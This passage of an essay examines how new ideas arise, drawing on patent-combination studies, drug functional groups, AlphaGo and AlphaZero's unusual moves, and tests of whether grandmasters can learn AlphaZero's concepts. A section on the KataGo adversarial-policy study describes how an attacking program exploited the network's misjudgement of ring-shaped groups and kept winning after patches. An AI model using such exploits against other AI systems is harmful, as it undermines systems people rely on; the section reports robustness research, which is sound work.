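Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. They counted technologies using the codes that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office attach to each patent. In the code 505/160, for example, 505 is the class for superconductor technology, and 160 narrows it to measuring or testing systems that use superconductors above 30 kelvin. The system has 474 classes and about 161,000 codes. A patent's codes cover only the technologies responsible for its novelty. Whenever the office creates a code, examiners add it to all the older patents that fit.

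A small example in the paper shows how the counting works. In year 1 there are two patents, one with code A and one with codes A and B. In year 2 the patent office grants three more, one with A and B, one with C, D and E, and one with E alone. The five patents use five codes but only four distinct combinations: A, AB, CDE and E (a single code counts as a combination). The second AB patent adds no new code or combination, so Youn and colleagues would call it a refinement. The CDE patent adds three codes and one combination. The patent with E alone adds a combination but no code, because E already appears in CDE.

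In the real data, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes grew at similar rates until about 1870. After that, the number of codes grew much more slowly, while patents and combinations kept rising together. The patent office had accumulated about 150,000 of its codes by the late nineteenth century, according to this count. Over the whole period, 77% of patents had two or more codes. Patents with a single code fell from nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century to about 12% now.

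The number of distinct combinations rose by about 0.6 for every new patent, and this ratio held for almost 200 years. So about 60% of patents introduced a combination that nobody had patented before, and about 40% reused an existing one. These categories correspond roughly to three of the four kinds of novelty:

| Kind of novelty | Nearest match in the patent record | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Known plan | A patent that reuses an existing combination of codes | About 40% |
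| New combination | A patent whose codes have never appeared together as a set | About 60%, including the few that also contain a new code |
| Revalued option | None, because codes do not record what experts had rejected | Unknown |
| New element | A patent that brings in a new code | Rare since the late nineteenth century |

The match for known plans is loose. Even a patent that reuses a combination has to improve on earlier inventions in some way.

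Inventors have also left most combinations untried. The 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs, and the office has granted only about ten million patents. Many of the missing combinations are useless, such as Youn and colleagues' example of an espresso-making toothbrush. But if even a small fraction of the untried combinations are useful, a planner could outdo human inventors for a very long time without introducing any new element. Many of its plans would then be new as wholes, though made entirely of known parts.

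Other studies also find that new elements are rare. In a 2011 working paper, Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky used the same codes to sort the novelty in patents by source, and found "a very limited role" for original technologies. Strumsky and Lobo (2019), in *Sources of inventive novelty*, repeated the analysis with the more finely divided system that the patent office adopted in 2013. Inventions with previously unseen technologies were very rare under both systems, so the result does not depend on which system is used.

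The steady rate of 0.6 is less certain. Leeuw and colleagues found that the reuse of existing technologies had been rising and had recently overtaken recombination as the source of most new patents. *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (2017) reports that patents have made fewer and fewer novel connections since the 1950s. But Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which the share of patents based on a novel combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions. A patent that adds one routine code to a common set counts as a new combination under Youn and colleagues' definition, but it might not count as a novel connection under a stricter one.

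Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, also found a sudden change. They digitised the yearbooks of the US patent office and found that inventions combining technologies in radically new ways took off in the early 1920s. Companies were setting up industrial research laboratories at the time, and these produced a disproportionate share of such inventions, especially when teams filed the patents. Hartog and colleagues argue that as knowledge grows, it spreads over more and more specialists, and that laboratories made it easier to bring them together. If the difficulty of assembling expertise has held people back, a planner that knew every field would have a particular advantage in finding new combinations.

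### Evidence from medicines

Patent examiners create their codes for legal and administrative purposes, but chemistry provides a unit that doesn't depend on them. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke patented anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. Teng counted a drug as novel if it contained a functional group that no earlier drug had used, and as a recombination if it combined known groups for the first time. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were recombinations and 13% were novel.

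Thirteen per cent is much more than "very rare", so the answer depends heavily on the unit. The share of novel drugs fell over time as the share of recombinations rose.

New elements may be important even though they are rare. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new functional group produced a larger stock-market response when the company patented them, and later patents cited them more often. A new group can also be used in many later drugs. In Teng's model of the industry, removing recombination would cut growth by 80% in the short run and eventually end it, because new groups get harder to find. Rewards for novelty give growth a strong but temporary boost. A planner that followed the human pattern would therefore produce mostly combinations, with an occasional new element that made many more combinations possible. A reviewer would want to know about each new element.

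### Do unusual combinations do better?

A new combination can still be unremarkable. Kim, Cerigo and colleagues (2015), in *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact*, measured how unusual each pairing of codes is by comparing the number of patents that carry both codes with the number expected if the codes were shuffled among patents at random.

In their illustration there are 41 patents, 20 with code A and 16 with code B. Shuffling the codes at random would put A and B together on about 7.8 patents (20 × 16 ÷ 41), but they appear together on only one. That is about 4.3 standard deviations below that expected number, so this very unusual pairing scores −4.3. Two codes that appear together more often than chance would predict get a positive score.

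For each patent with several codes, Kim and colleagues used the median score of its pairings to measure how conventional the core of the invention was, and the lowest score to find its most unusual pairing. They called a patent a hit if it ranked in the top 5% by citations received in its first five years. Patents with a conventional core and one unusual pairing were hits most often, almost 9% of the time. Patents made up entirely of unusual pairings did worst of the four groups compared.

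The 9% figure needs some caution because Kim and colleagues chose the cut-offs between groups to maximize the highest hit rate, and the most successful group then contained only about 0.1% of patents. With more ordinary cut-offs, that group still did best, but by a smaller margin. Citations measure influence on later inventors, and an influential invention may not be a good one.

*Measuring technological novelty with patent-based indicators* (Verhoeven, Bakker and Veugelers, 2015) also counts an invention as more novel if it draws on fields of knowledge that inventors had not connected before. The patents it identifies as novel vary more in impact than others and are more likely to be among the most cited. On either measure, unusual inventions have uncertain results that are sometimes very good. If successful plans resemble successful patents, a reviewer will often find precedents for most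 of a plan but none for one particular connection between its parts, and should spend most of the available time on that connection.

### What patents leave out

The codes that examiners assign to patents can understate how new an invention is. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique for joining genetic material from different sources, was a breakthrough. Yet 20 of its 24 codes belong to a single class, so by Youn and colleagues' measure of breadth it combines mostly closely related technologies. Examiners also add new codes to old patents, which can make a code look older than it is. If an examiner created a code in 1985 and a patent from 1890 fit it, the code would seem to have existed since 1890. This may account for some of the apparent slowdown after 1870. Functional groups have a similar weakness as a measure of novelty, since a drug made entirely of familiar groups may act on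 the body in a way that no earlier drug did.

Patents also cover less than plans do. The office limits each patent to one invention involving a few closely related technologies, so the Wright brothers' 1906 patent covers a method of controlling a flying machine, not the whole aeroplane. A plan that coordinates hundreds of steps, such as ring vaccination or Grant's march on Vicksburg, would not appear in these data. Plans of that kind often succeed by choosing an option that others had dismissed. The patent codes cannot detect this, so the share of revalued options in human planning could be large.

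Patents show what people have managed to invent. People may recombine because the best inventions are combinations, or because human minds and research budgets limit them to combining familiar things. The patent studies cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that recombination alone can support an enormous amount of progress.

### The polymerase chain reaction

An invention made entirely of familiar parts can do something that none of the parts does alone. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which Kary Mullis devised at the biotechnology company Cetus in 1983, copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Heat separates the DNA's two strands. As the mixture cools, short pieces of synthetic DNA called primers attach at either end of the stretch. An enzyme, DNA polymerase, then builds a new strand from each primer, and the cycle repeats. Each copy serves as a template in the next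 cycle, so the amount roughly doubles each time, and 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion.

Youn and colleagues list PCR as an example of combination because it requires fine control of heating and cooling cycles and the ability to isolate short DNA fragments. Arthur calls it radically novel, along with radar and the turbojet. They could agree on every fact about PCR's parts and still classify it differently, because Arthur looks for a new principle. Repeated doubling was already familiar from bacterial growth, so PCR is probably best described as a new combination, with a principle that was new to copying DNA.

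A reviewer in 1983 could have checked each step of PCR against laboratory experience and found nothing wrong. Biochemists knew that heat separates DNA strands and that polymerase copies them. Once the method was explained, any of them could have worked out that it would make a billion copies, so it was recognisable in that sense. But the reviewer would not have learned from experience with the separate steps that a trace of blood or a single hair would one day be enough to identify a person. Nor would the reviewer have learned of PCR's characteristic fault, which arises only when the steps work together. A stray molecule of DNA from an earlier experiment does no harm in most laboratory work, but PCR may copy it a billion times and produce a convincing false result.

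## Did game-playing systems find strategies that people had never used?

The patent studies cover only human inventions, so they don't compare people with machines. Board games allow that comparison because players have recorded games of Go and chess for centuries, and researchers can check whether a program wins with moves that people had already played. Most of the famous results date from 2016 to 2018, and analysis with stronger programs has since changed the conclusions about some of them.

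In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. Players count lines inwards from the edge. Stones on the third line help secure territory along the edge, and stones on the fourth line help build influence over the open areas around them.

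### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and then from self-play, beat Lee Sedol four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 as a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side nearer the centre.

In the trade that usually follows a shoulder hit, the opponent extends along the edge and gains territory there, while the attacker builds a row of stones facing the centre. The target is normally a stone on the third line, which has two lines beneath it, so the opponent gains about two points of territory for each stone added. AlphaGo played on the fifth line against Lee's stone on the fourth, which let Lee gain about three points for each stone. Professionals generally thought that was too much to give away.

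Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the live broadcast, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere because he assumed someone had entered the wrong point. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier and then advised DeepMind, was also puzzled, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the others.

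After the match, Google put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. This estimate, from AlphaGo's policy network, shows that the move was very unexpected in that position, but not that nobody had ever played a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Google gave the same odds for a move that Lee himself played, move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. People can also play such unlikely moves fairly often, because there are more than 300 legal moves early in a game of Go. If 200 of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a person would still play one of them about once in every 50 turns.

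Players can now check Move 37 with KataGo, an open-source program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. According to its main developer, the policy network in a recent version gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The evaluation of the game barely changes across that move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a published KataGo analysis, shows the program making one other exchange first and then playing the same move.

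AlphaGo's network estimated what a human would play, while KataGo's network learns to predict what KataGo's own search will choose. The 25% therefore means that a move far outside human habits in 2016 is now an ordinary candidate for a strong program, suggested by the network without deep calculation. It doesn't mean that a quarter of today's players would find the move. According to the developer, the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals in 2016 had no experience suggesting that they would be.

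DeepMind still rates the move more highly. In *From games to biology and beyond*, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), calls it "decisive" because the stone was in exactly the right position about a hundred moves later. That may be so, but if other moves were about as good, AlphaGo would probably have won without it. *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum discussion from the day of the game, reports a professional's view that Lee made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a fight at the top of the board. This is consistent with AlphaGo winning through many small advantages.

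Move 37, a shoulder hit, is best described as a familiar kind of move that players had undervalued. Some commentators, once they accepted that the move was deliberate, said that it was known to be bad. They were wrong, but the moves they would have preferred may have been only slightly worse.

### AlphaGo's other innovations

Some of AlphaGo's less famous moves influenced how people play more than its famous ones did. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan Hui, 2017) describes several of them. It also notes that AlphaGo had learned the modern corner sequences from its human training data and usually played them, so its innovations were exceptions among mostly known plans.

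The early 3-3 invasion is one exception. A player places a stone on the third line from both edges in a corner the opponent has claimed. The textbook sequence secures the corner but gives the opponent a strong wall facing the rest of the board, so players had long thought the invasion unsuitable for the opening. AlphaGo left out four stones of that sequence. Its corner was slightly less secure, but it could escape along the side or finish the sequence later, and the opponent gained only moderate influence. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried this in an official game.

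Another is a variation of the Magic Sword, a complex family of corner sequences in which one player usually gets the corner and the other gets the side. AlphaGo often gave up its access to the outside in return for territory, which left the opponent with a powerful wall. Most players would not have considered this. AlphaGo's next move approached the wall, which was less valuable than it looked because it could become a target if the opponent did not reinforce it. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, later played the line in a tournament and won the game.

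In the strangest example, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line. Go players have a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third line territory and the second line only defeat. The stones earned just four points of territory and made the opponent stronger. But they kept two groups of the opponent's stones apart, and AlphaGo gradually wore down the opponent's influence from above and below until it had a winning advantage.

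All three are revalued options, although the shortened 3-3 invasion is also a new sequence. In each case players knew the moves but avoided them for a stated reason, which was usually sound as a general rule. AlphaGo did better by evaluating the wall or the second-line stones in the particular position.

Baker and Fan were describing their own company's program, but later play largely supports their account. In January 2017 an improved version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals. KataGo's main developer says that today's programs rate the human's position as very bad by the end of the opening in many of those games, and that this would probably happen less often if professionals played such a match today. Opening fashions have changed a great deal since then. The same developer doubts that this matters much in games between people, because a small advantage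 in the opening is easily lost among later mistakes. Programs probably help human players more by pointing out errors quickly and consistently. Lee Sedol (Lee, 2024, in *8 years later*) thinks that students can learn far more by studying games that AI has played.

### Programs that never saw a human game

AlphaGo first trained on human games, so its ordinary moves might simply reflect that training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games. It was given only the rules and began with random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

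AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew. After three hours it greedily captured stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive. It also found five corner sequences common among professionals, including the small avalanche and the "attach and draw back". It sometimes learned things in a different order than people do. Beginners soon learn the ladder, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood it only much later in training.

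After 47 hours of training, the program played the 3-3 invasion more than any other corner sequence, in a form that professionals also used, but it later preferred a new variation. Silver and colleagues report that it ultimately favoured corner sequences that were previously unknown. Each combined familiar kinds of move in an order that people had not recorded.

Another result in the paper gives a rough measure of how much AlphaGo Zero's play differed from human play. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human amateur games, then tested how often each network's first choice matched the move a professional had made. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of the time and AlphaGo Zero's matched 49.0%. The self-trained player was much stronger, so Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a qualitatively different strategy.

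The gap is only about five percentage points, though. A network that had never seen a human game matched professionals' moves about half the time. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since many positions have only one sensible move. But a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days and played far better, matched them slightly more often, at 51.3%. If planners moved steadily away from human play as they got stronger, this figure should have fallen. This is only modest evidence that stronger planners mostly recombine known ideas, because it compares just two networks, which differ in size, and a few unusual moves can decide a game.

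In another comparison, by contrast, human examples may have held the system back. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started it on human games. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. However, Master also used hand-designed features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

AlphaZero, a more general program, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in the same way. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) compared its chess games with the 12 most popular human openings, each of which appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero found all 12 independently, including the Queen's Gambit, the French Defence, the Ruy Lopez and three forms of the Sicilian Defence, and played them frequently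 during training. In 1,200 games started from these openings against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) traces how AlphaZero's choice of first move changed during training. AlphaZero began by treating all first moves alike and then concentrated on a few, whereas human players mostly advanced the king's pawn two squares at first and widened their choice over the centuries. The researchers also tested whether a simple formula could calculate human ideas, such as threats or king safety, from the network's internal activity. For many ideas it could, and the formulas became more accurate as training went on. This method finds only the ideas that researchers think to look for, so it could not have detected a principle that people lacked. A later study addressed this limitation by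 extracting ideas from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero departed further from human habits in shogi. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, deviating on the first move. In DeepMind's summary of the work, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), Yoshiharu Habu, one of the greatest shogi players, remarked that it moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory and apparently into danger, yet stayed in control. The summary also reports that in chess the program valued pieces less than players expected and gave them up early for long-term gains. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler compared AlphaZero's games to "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". People already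 knew about exposed kings and sacrifices, but AlphaZero valued these options differently.

If games are ranked by richness, as Section 2 proposes, programs should depart more from human practice in richer games. Chess, shogi and Go loosely fit this prediction. AlphaZero kept the popular openings in chess and dropped one of two in shogi, which is harder for computers, while AlphaGo Zero ended up with corner sequences unknown to human players in Go. But chess players had been checking their openings with strong programs for two decades before AlphaZero, whereas shogi and Go programs had only recently beaten human champions. The popular chess openings may have survived because machines had already helped to weed out the bad ones.

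AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess even though it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 60 million. It had learned to judge positions from millions of practice games, and this training made up for its slower search.

### Libratus and poker

Poker differs from Go and chess in that players can't see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to be hard to predict. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player may bet any amount.

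Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* describes two habits of a poker AI. It varied the size of its bets wildly, and it sometimes "limped", entering a hand with the smallest permitted bet when professionals would normally raise or fold. Professionals had long criticised both tactics, so these were known options that turned out to be more valuable than people had thought. According to Breaking Defense, people later tried to copy them but often failed, probably because such tactics work only in the right proportions. A player who bets large amounts only with strong hands gives them away, so the large bets have to include bluffs at the right rate, which is hard for a person to maintain over thousands of hands. The account is one sentence in an article about military command, so it is weak evidence about poker, but it suggests how an expert could recognise every bet and still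 be unable to reproduce the strategy.

### An attack on KataGo

The most unusual strategy in any of these games came from a program that plays Go badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained this program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned by playing a fixed version of KataGo rather than itself, and while searching for a move it could query KataGo's network to predict the reply. Like any other player, it could only place stones or pass. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

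Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. Under the computer rules in use, a few adversary stones left in KataGo's territory stopped that territory from counting. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. When the researchers blocked this trick, further training produced the cyclic attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

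The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. But it lost to human amateurs, who do not make the mistake it relies on.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. In one of those wins, he had given it nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. Other people have since beaten several other strong programs in the same way. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and analysing with KataGo since 2019.

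KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training. That stopped the original adversary, but the adversary won again after further training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new cyclic adversary won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. So the weakness lasted well over a year after its publication.

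The cyclic attack could be classed as more than one of the four kinds of novelty. Surrounding a group is the most basic idea in Go, and players have always tried to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so the attack looks like a new combination of old ideas. But like some of the inventions Arthur describes, it depends on a newly discovered effect: these networks misjudge groups that form a ring. If a new principle counts as a new element, the attack is the best candidate among the games. However, the principle applies only to a type of opponent, and the attack doesn't work against a competent person.

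The episode also limits how far anyone should trust KataGo's evaluations, including that of Move 37, because it shows that a program far stronger than people can still be confidently wrong in a situation that a beginner would handle. The known weakness probably doesn't affect the Move 37 evaluation, since that position had no ring of stones.

### Do fixed rules make new elements impossible?

Sorting the cases shows that revalued options are the most common kind of surprise:

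| Case | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|
| Standard Go corner sequences and chess openings that programs rediscovered | Known plan |
| AlphaGo Zero's previously unknown corner sequences | New combination |
| Move 37 | Revalued option |
| Early 3-3 invasion, Magic Sword variation, second-line stones | Revalued option |
| AlphaZero's early sacrifices and exposed shogi king | Revalued option |
| Libratus's varied bets and limping | Revalued option |
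| Cyclic attack on KataGo | New combination, or possibly a new element |

This list includes only moves that people found worth writing about, so it is weak evidence of how common each kind is. In most positions a strong program probably plays a move that professionals would also consider.

One objection is that the table could hardly have included new elements. The rules of Go permit a player to place a stone or pass, and every empty point has always been open to human players. A program can therefore only combine known moves or value them differently, so the near absence of new elements is not evidence about planners outside games.

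The objection is right about components. AlphaGo could not introduce a new kind of stone, whereas someone planning a vaccination campaign can introduce a new kind of needle. But a new element can also be a principle, and players can find new principles under fixed rules. The rules of Go do not mention ladders or influence, which people had to discover. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered both from the rules alone, so self-play can evidently produce principles of this importance. In Go it mostly produced principles that people already had, along with better judgement about when to apply them. This is some evidence that human players had already found most of the major principles, although observers may have missed others because they had no name for them.

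The result also depends on the unit, as it did with patents. If the elements of Go are single moves, no program can add one. If they are whole positions, nearly every game contains new ones, because the board allows about 10^170 positions and people have seen only a tiny fraction. Principles and standard sequences fall between these and are probably the most useful units for a reviewer, since experts use them to explain why a plan should work.

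Hassabis makes a similar distinction between Move 37, which he regards as a glimpse of machine creativity, and true invention, which he thinks would require a system to devise a game as deep and elegant as Go. In Boden's terms, that would mean changing the rules, whereas the programs explored what the existing rules allowed. These matches could not have tested that ability, because DeepMind and the other developers chose the game, the legal moves and the definition of winning before training began.

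## Could experts understand the machine's new ideas once they saw them?

Go professionals came to admire Move 37 after the game, but one example can't show whether experts generally understand a stronger player's moves. Experts can also understand a move to different degrees. They might accept that it works, explain why it works, or find similar moves unaided in new positions. Researchers have mostly tested the last of these, probably because it is the easiest to score.

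### Looking for ideas that people lack

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that chess players already had, and found many of them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas that players lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each activation (16,384 in one of the layers they searched). Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the idea. They wanted the direction to be sparse, with most weights equal to zero, because they define a concept as a unit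 of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it.

To find a direction, they compared lines of play. AlphaZero's search produces the sequence of moves that it prefers and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues looked for the smallest weights that score the preferred line at least as high as a rejected line at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here v is the list of weights, ‖v‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

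Suppose the network had only three activations. After one move, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and a rejected line gives (2, 3, 4). A direction that rewards a high second number separates them, but so does one that rewards a low third number. If another rejected line gives (2, 4, 0), rewarding a low third number no longer works, but rewarding a high second number still does. Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones to rule out directions that fit by accident.

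The starting positions were ones in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 60% against the weaker. An idea that explains their disagreement probably arrived late in training, after the program had mastered the basics.

Many of the directions found this way are useless because they fit only one position or repeat something players already know. One filter therefore tested whether another network could learn the idea. For each direction, Schut and colleagues collected more positions whose preferred lines satisfied the same inequalities. The student was the latest version from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of these positions, so it could play chess but did not know the idea. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the positions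 and tested it on the rest. Students trained on an idea's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set improved them as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play would have.

This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report the figure where they describe choosing the student, so some candidates may have dropped out because no version of the program was weak enough on them to serve as the student. The figure is therefore not quite the share of AlphaZero's ideas that nobody could learn.

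Another filter tested the candidates for novelty. Schut and colleagues passed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in which each group varied. They then tried to rebuild each candidate from each set of directions, and kept it only if AlphaZero's set rebuilt it more accurately, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates and left fewer than 2% of the original ones. The filter measures novelty only indirectly, since a grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it.

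The same data give a rough idea of how far the program's chess extends beyond human chess. In the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched, AlphaZero's games spanned about 5% and 3.5% more independent directions than the grandmasters' games. These figures don't show how much the two spaces overlap, but they give no sign that the program's games are vastly richer in ideas.

### Four grandmasters and a queen sacrifice

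The pupils were four grandmasters with current or former world championship titles. Each tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four ideas. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, the players had two hours for the first set, one hour with the answers and two hours for the final set. Each player's total of 36 to 48 puzzles counts the first set twice, and each score rests on only 12 to 16 puzzles.

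| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. The earlier version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16.

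In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where it attacked a knight. Black would drive it away by advancing a pawn next to the king, and the bishop would then retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only apparent gain from the detour is a small weakness in front of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points for six. White then keeps improving the position of the other pieces rather than attacking quickly. White stands better in this line because Black's pawn has advanced, and would be losing if the pawn were still on its starting square.

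Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and that a queen sacrifice can work. Joining the two for a long-term advantage surprised the grandmaster who studied this idea, so it is a new combination. It also contains a revalued option, because AlphaZero gives less weight to the count of pieces than people do. The grandmaster solved none of the idea's four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards, and called it "useful" but "not natural".

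The evidence that the players learned the ideas is suggestive at best. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12, and that scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and fell on two. Whole-number changes in that pattern would give a standard error of at least 0.3, unless they calculated it in some other way. The gain is probably still more than luck, but by a much smaller margin than the published standard error implies.

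The study also had no control group. A strong player who got most of a set of strange puzzles wrong might start looking for stranger moves, and that alone could raise the next score. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think it less likely with players who search for non-obvious moves all the time. A control group of a few grandmasters studying unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to test it.

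The result is also limited because the grandmasters saw only ideas that passed the teachability filter, meaning that a network could learn them from examples. The study therefore supports the claim that some of AlphaZero's unusual ideas are teachable, but it doesn't estimate how many are.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think the share could be small. In a different chess network of grandmaster strength, human ideas such as control of the centre could be read from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper layers with only 50–65%. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". A less dramatic explanation is that the deeper layers have shifted from describing the position to choosing a move, and so no longer keep the description in an easily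 readable form.

### What professional Go players learned

Go provides a much larger sample, although the data are observational. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they used KataGo to choose a move and to estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality score of the professional's move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the score is 97.

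Professional play hardly improved by this measure between 1950 and 2016, then improved sharply. About 40% of all moves in the data matched KataGo's first choice.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that departs at move 10 scores 50. Scores tend to fall over time because new games take longer to depart from a growing database, but after 2016 they jumped.

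New moves also came closer in quality to other moves. Before 2016, a move that departed from the record was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and new moves by about 1.11, so the gap shrank to about 0.09. For most of the period, then, professionals were right to stick to known sequences.

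Players might simply have memorised KataGo's choices. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, where almost every game has already left the record and nobody could have memorised an answer. Those improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from KataGo's own games to the database, dated just before the change, so that copied moves would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty barely changed.

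Professionals had evidently learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions. However, KataGo's evaluations are the measure of quality throughout, so an improvement means that players moved closer to those evaluations, which are usually but not always right.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from 2014 to 2020. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, players could study its published games, but their play improved only slightly. Clear improvement began after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero came out. It showed the moves it was considering, the chance of winning after each, and how it expected play to continue. Most of the gain came in each player's first 50 moves of a game, and later play did not improve. Korean men doing military service had little access to the programs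 and showed almost no improvement, which supports the idea that the programs were responsible. But these men played at most one tournament a month, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) place the start earlier in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, at February 2017, when an update made an older program called Leela stronger than any human. They examined 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the update, an average opening move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. The gain was around 0.2 points in the first quarter after the update and grew by a little over 0.1 points in each later quarter. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and weaker players more than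 stronger ones.

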